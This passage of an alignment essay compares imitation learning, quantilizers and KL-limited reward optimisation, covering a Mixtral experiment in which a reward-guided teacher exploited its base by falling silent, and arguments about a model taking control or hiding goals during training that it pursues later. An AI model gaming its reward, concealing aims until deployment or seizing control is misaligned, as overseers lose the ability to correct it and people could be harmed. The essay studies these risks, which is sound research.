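Suppose an expert causes a disaster once in a million outputs and a guided model causes one once in a thousand. Apart from this, they behave identically. The TV between them is

0.001 − 0.000001 = 0.000999,

so the best possible discriminator is right 50.05% of the time. For that advantage to reach three standard deviations, the accuracy test described earlier needs about nine million held-out outputs. The density ratio for the disaster is 1,000.

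A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a TV of 0.9 from the expert, so a discriminator can identify it 95% of the time, but it causes at most one disaster in 100,000 outputs. The model that looks almost exactly like the expert causes disasters at least 100 times as often.

Counting disasters directly takes far fewer samples. In 3,000 outputs, the guided model has a 95% chance of causing at least one disaster, while the expert has a 0.3% chance. But the evaluator has to know what to count and be able to recognise it, perhaps in a simulator, before anyone is harmed. Showing that a model is as safe as the expert is also harder than showing that it isn't. Establishing with 95% confidence that the model's rate is no higher than one in a million would take about three million outputs without a disaster.

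Training under a TV limit would make this problem worse. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that when an agent maximises reward within such a limit, only the actions with the highest expected reward become more probable. If a flawed reward scores a disastrous action highest, the agent will shift as much probability to that action as the limit allows, even if the base perfectly imitates a trustworthy person.

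KL(guided‖expert) is better because it is infinite if the model does something the expert never does. But it still only weakly limits how often the model does things the expert does very rarely. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL of at most 2.3 from its base, and another model with a KL of 2.3 could cause the one-in-a-million disaster in about 20% of its outputs.

The reward-tilted distribution limits the density ratio to exp(w/β), where w is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. If w is 1, the limit is about 55 at β = 0.25 but about 10⁴³⁴ at β = 0.001, which is too large to offer any protection.

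### When the base model only imitates the expert

These limits are all relative to the base model, which in practice is trained to imitate people. Cohen and colleagues argue that a KL penalty towards such a model can fail to prevent behaviour that those people would avoid.

Part of the problem is that imitation training reduces the forward KL, KL(expert‖imitator), rather than the reverse. If the imitator takes an action 1% of the time that the expert never takes, and otherwise matches the expert, the forward KL is only 0.01. A guided model identical to the imitator then has a KL(guided‖imitator) of 0 but an infinite KL(guided‖expert).

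Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every program that could explain the expert's behaviour and gives shorter ones more weight. Each program that explains the data has a variant that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then pursues the reward. Both fit the data equally well, because the event has never happened. If describing the event, the reward and the switch takes 20 extra bits, the variants have about a millionth (2⁻²⁰) of the original programs' weight. A guided model can therefore adopt the variants' behaviour after the event with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats, however long it continues.

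More training data hardly helps. As the dataset grows, the simplest event missing from it becomes more complex, but extremely slowly. Self-driving cars still meet new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The conclusion assumes that the imitator is close to the Bayesian ideal, which no computer can run. It also assumes that a simple new event occurs, that the guided model can find a high-reward policy, that near-maximal reward is harmful, and that the KL allowance is large enough to permit the switch.

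Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral, using a guided model as a teacher and the base model as its student. The teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, depending on how positive it sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5. When total KL divergence was limited to 20 per conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, so more replies fit into the 256-token conversation. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because once the silence was established, the base model also predicted more silence.

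GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the unguided teacher better than this version in 89% of comparisons, and better than a version with an allowance of 10 in 85%. In longer conversations with the same total allowance, silence was at least as common. Behaviour can therefore change completely even when the average KL per token is small.

This is good evidence that a guided model can exploit simple, unlikely patterns in its base. It is weaker evidence about what people would do, because the researchers only estimated how rare persistent silence is among real teachers. They also say they didn't test whether reward-maximising policies are simple in general. An allowance of 10 is also not especially tight, since best-of-n sampling would need about 60,000 draws to reach it by the formula given earlier.

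Readers of the LessWrong post by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues disagreed about how general the problem is. One argued that if a reward still makes sense in a new situation, a model can probably infer normal behaviour there too. Another replied that rewards often generalise further than behaviour, since someone could approve of curing malaria without recognising the intermediate steps as things they might do. Someone also suggested penalising abnormality in summaries of the output as well as in individual tokens. Persistent silence would stand out in a summary, but nobody in the discussion had tested the idea.

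Cohen and colleagues' own remedy is the more cautious imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the expert gives it, and asks the expert for help the rest of the time. For example, if there are two possible actions, and one plausible explanation gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 while the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the imitator uses 0.1 and 0.4 and asks for help half of the time.

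As long as the true explanation is among the plausible ones, this imitator never overestimates how often the expert would do something. A KL limit relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as one relative to the expert, and a quantilizer built on the imitator would have a density ratio of at most 1/q relative to the expert. The imitator's requests for help also become rare over time. However, the exact method requires too much computation, and the researchers had no practical approximation to test.

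### Mimicry as a goal

In *Against mimicry*, on the website Arbital, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. He grants that a perfect copycat would rule out most catastrophes in a simple and robust way. For example, it would not scheme to take over the world unless its user would. But he objects that real machines cannot copy people exactly, and that the best available approximation may be useless.

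In his example, a person stacks blocks in 3 seconds on 95% of attempts and knocks them over on the rest. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as a person does. Because people never stack slowly, each slow success makes the robot a worse imitation. KL(robot‖person) is 3.0 if the robot always fails and infinite if it has any chance of succeeding slowly. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which adversarial imitation minimises, is also lower if the robot always fails (0.59) than if it fails 5% of the time (0.66).

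Christiano says that always failing also makes the robot hardest to distinguish from the person, but this depends on the measure. The total variation distance (TV) from the person is 0.95 for both robots, so the best discriminator is right 97.5% of the time against either one. Using TV does not make mimicry a better training goal, because it gives the useful robot and the useless one the same score. The user wants a slow success, which the person never produces.

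A designer could hide the duration from the discriminator, so that a slow success looks like a human one. But the designer would then have to decide which differences matter, and the robot could move at any speed. Christiano suggests returning to maximisation, for example by rewarding the robot according to how well a rater thinks it reproduces the intended behaviour. That brings back the risk that the robot will exploit the rater.

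Supporters of imitation consider the risk from a flawed reward worse than imperfect copying. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that a highly capable imitator of people would very probably not cause human extinction. No person has gained total control over humanity, and few would accept extinction if they did, so a model that took control and let humanity die out would be imitating people extremely poorly. Training that rewards only resemblance to people gives a model no incentive to do these things, whereas a flawed reward might.

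The historical premise is weaker than it sounds, because people may have wanted to take over but lacked the opportunity. A takeover would be easy to tell from human behaviour once it happened, but the training data contain no situations in which one was possible. As with the rare disaster, good imitation on average is little evidence of how a model would behave in such situations.

Krueger raised a different concern in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*. A flexible model that learns to imitate human decisions should also learn something like the planning behind them. In Cohen and Hutter's version of his argument, the model might learn to "achieve this goal optimally" because that may be a simpler rule than "achieve it as a person would". They reply that people's actions are easy to distinguish from optimal ones, and that a model that acted like a person in most situations and optimally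 in a few would be a needlessly complicated explanation of the data.

Cohen and Hutter also discuss the possibility that a goal-directed process inside the imitator behaves well during training and pursues its own aims later. During training, its only useful work would be to approve the imitator's predictions, so they expect training to replace it with something simpler. They concede that this argument is not conclusive.

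A model might also be safe without closely resembling people. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* addresses the fear that training will produce drives unlike human ones, which become catastrophic in unfamiliar situations. The essay treats this concern as serious, but less worrying than some prominent pessimists believe, especially for systems with intermediate capabilities.

Cohen and Hutter's defence of imitation is compatible with the 2024 theorem, which they both helped to write. The theorem relies on a program that acts like a person until something new happens and then pursues a goal. Cohen and Hutter call this kind of program needlessly complicated in their reply to Krueger, but such programs can be improbable without being impossible. In the 20-bit example, an imitator sampled directly would follow one of them about once in a million times after the event, while a model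 guided by a flawed reward, with a KL allowance of 14, could do so every time.
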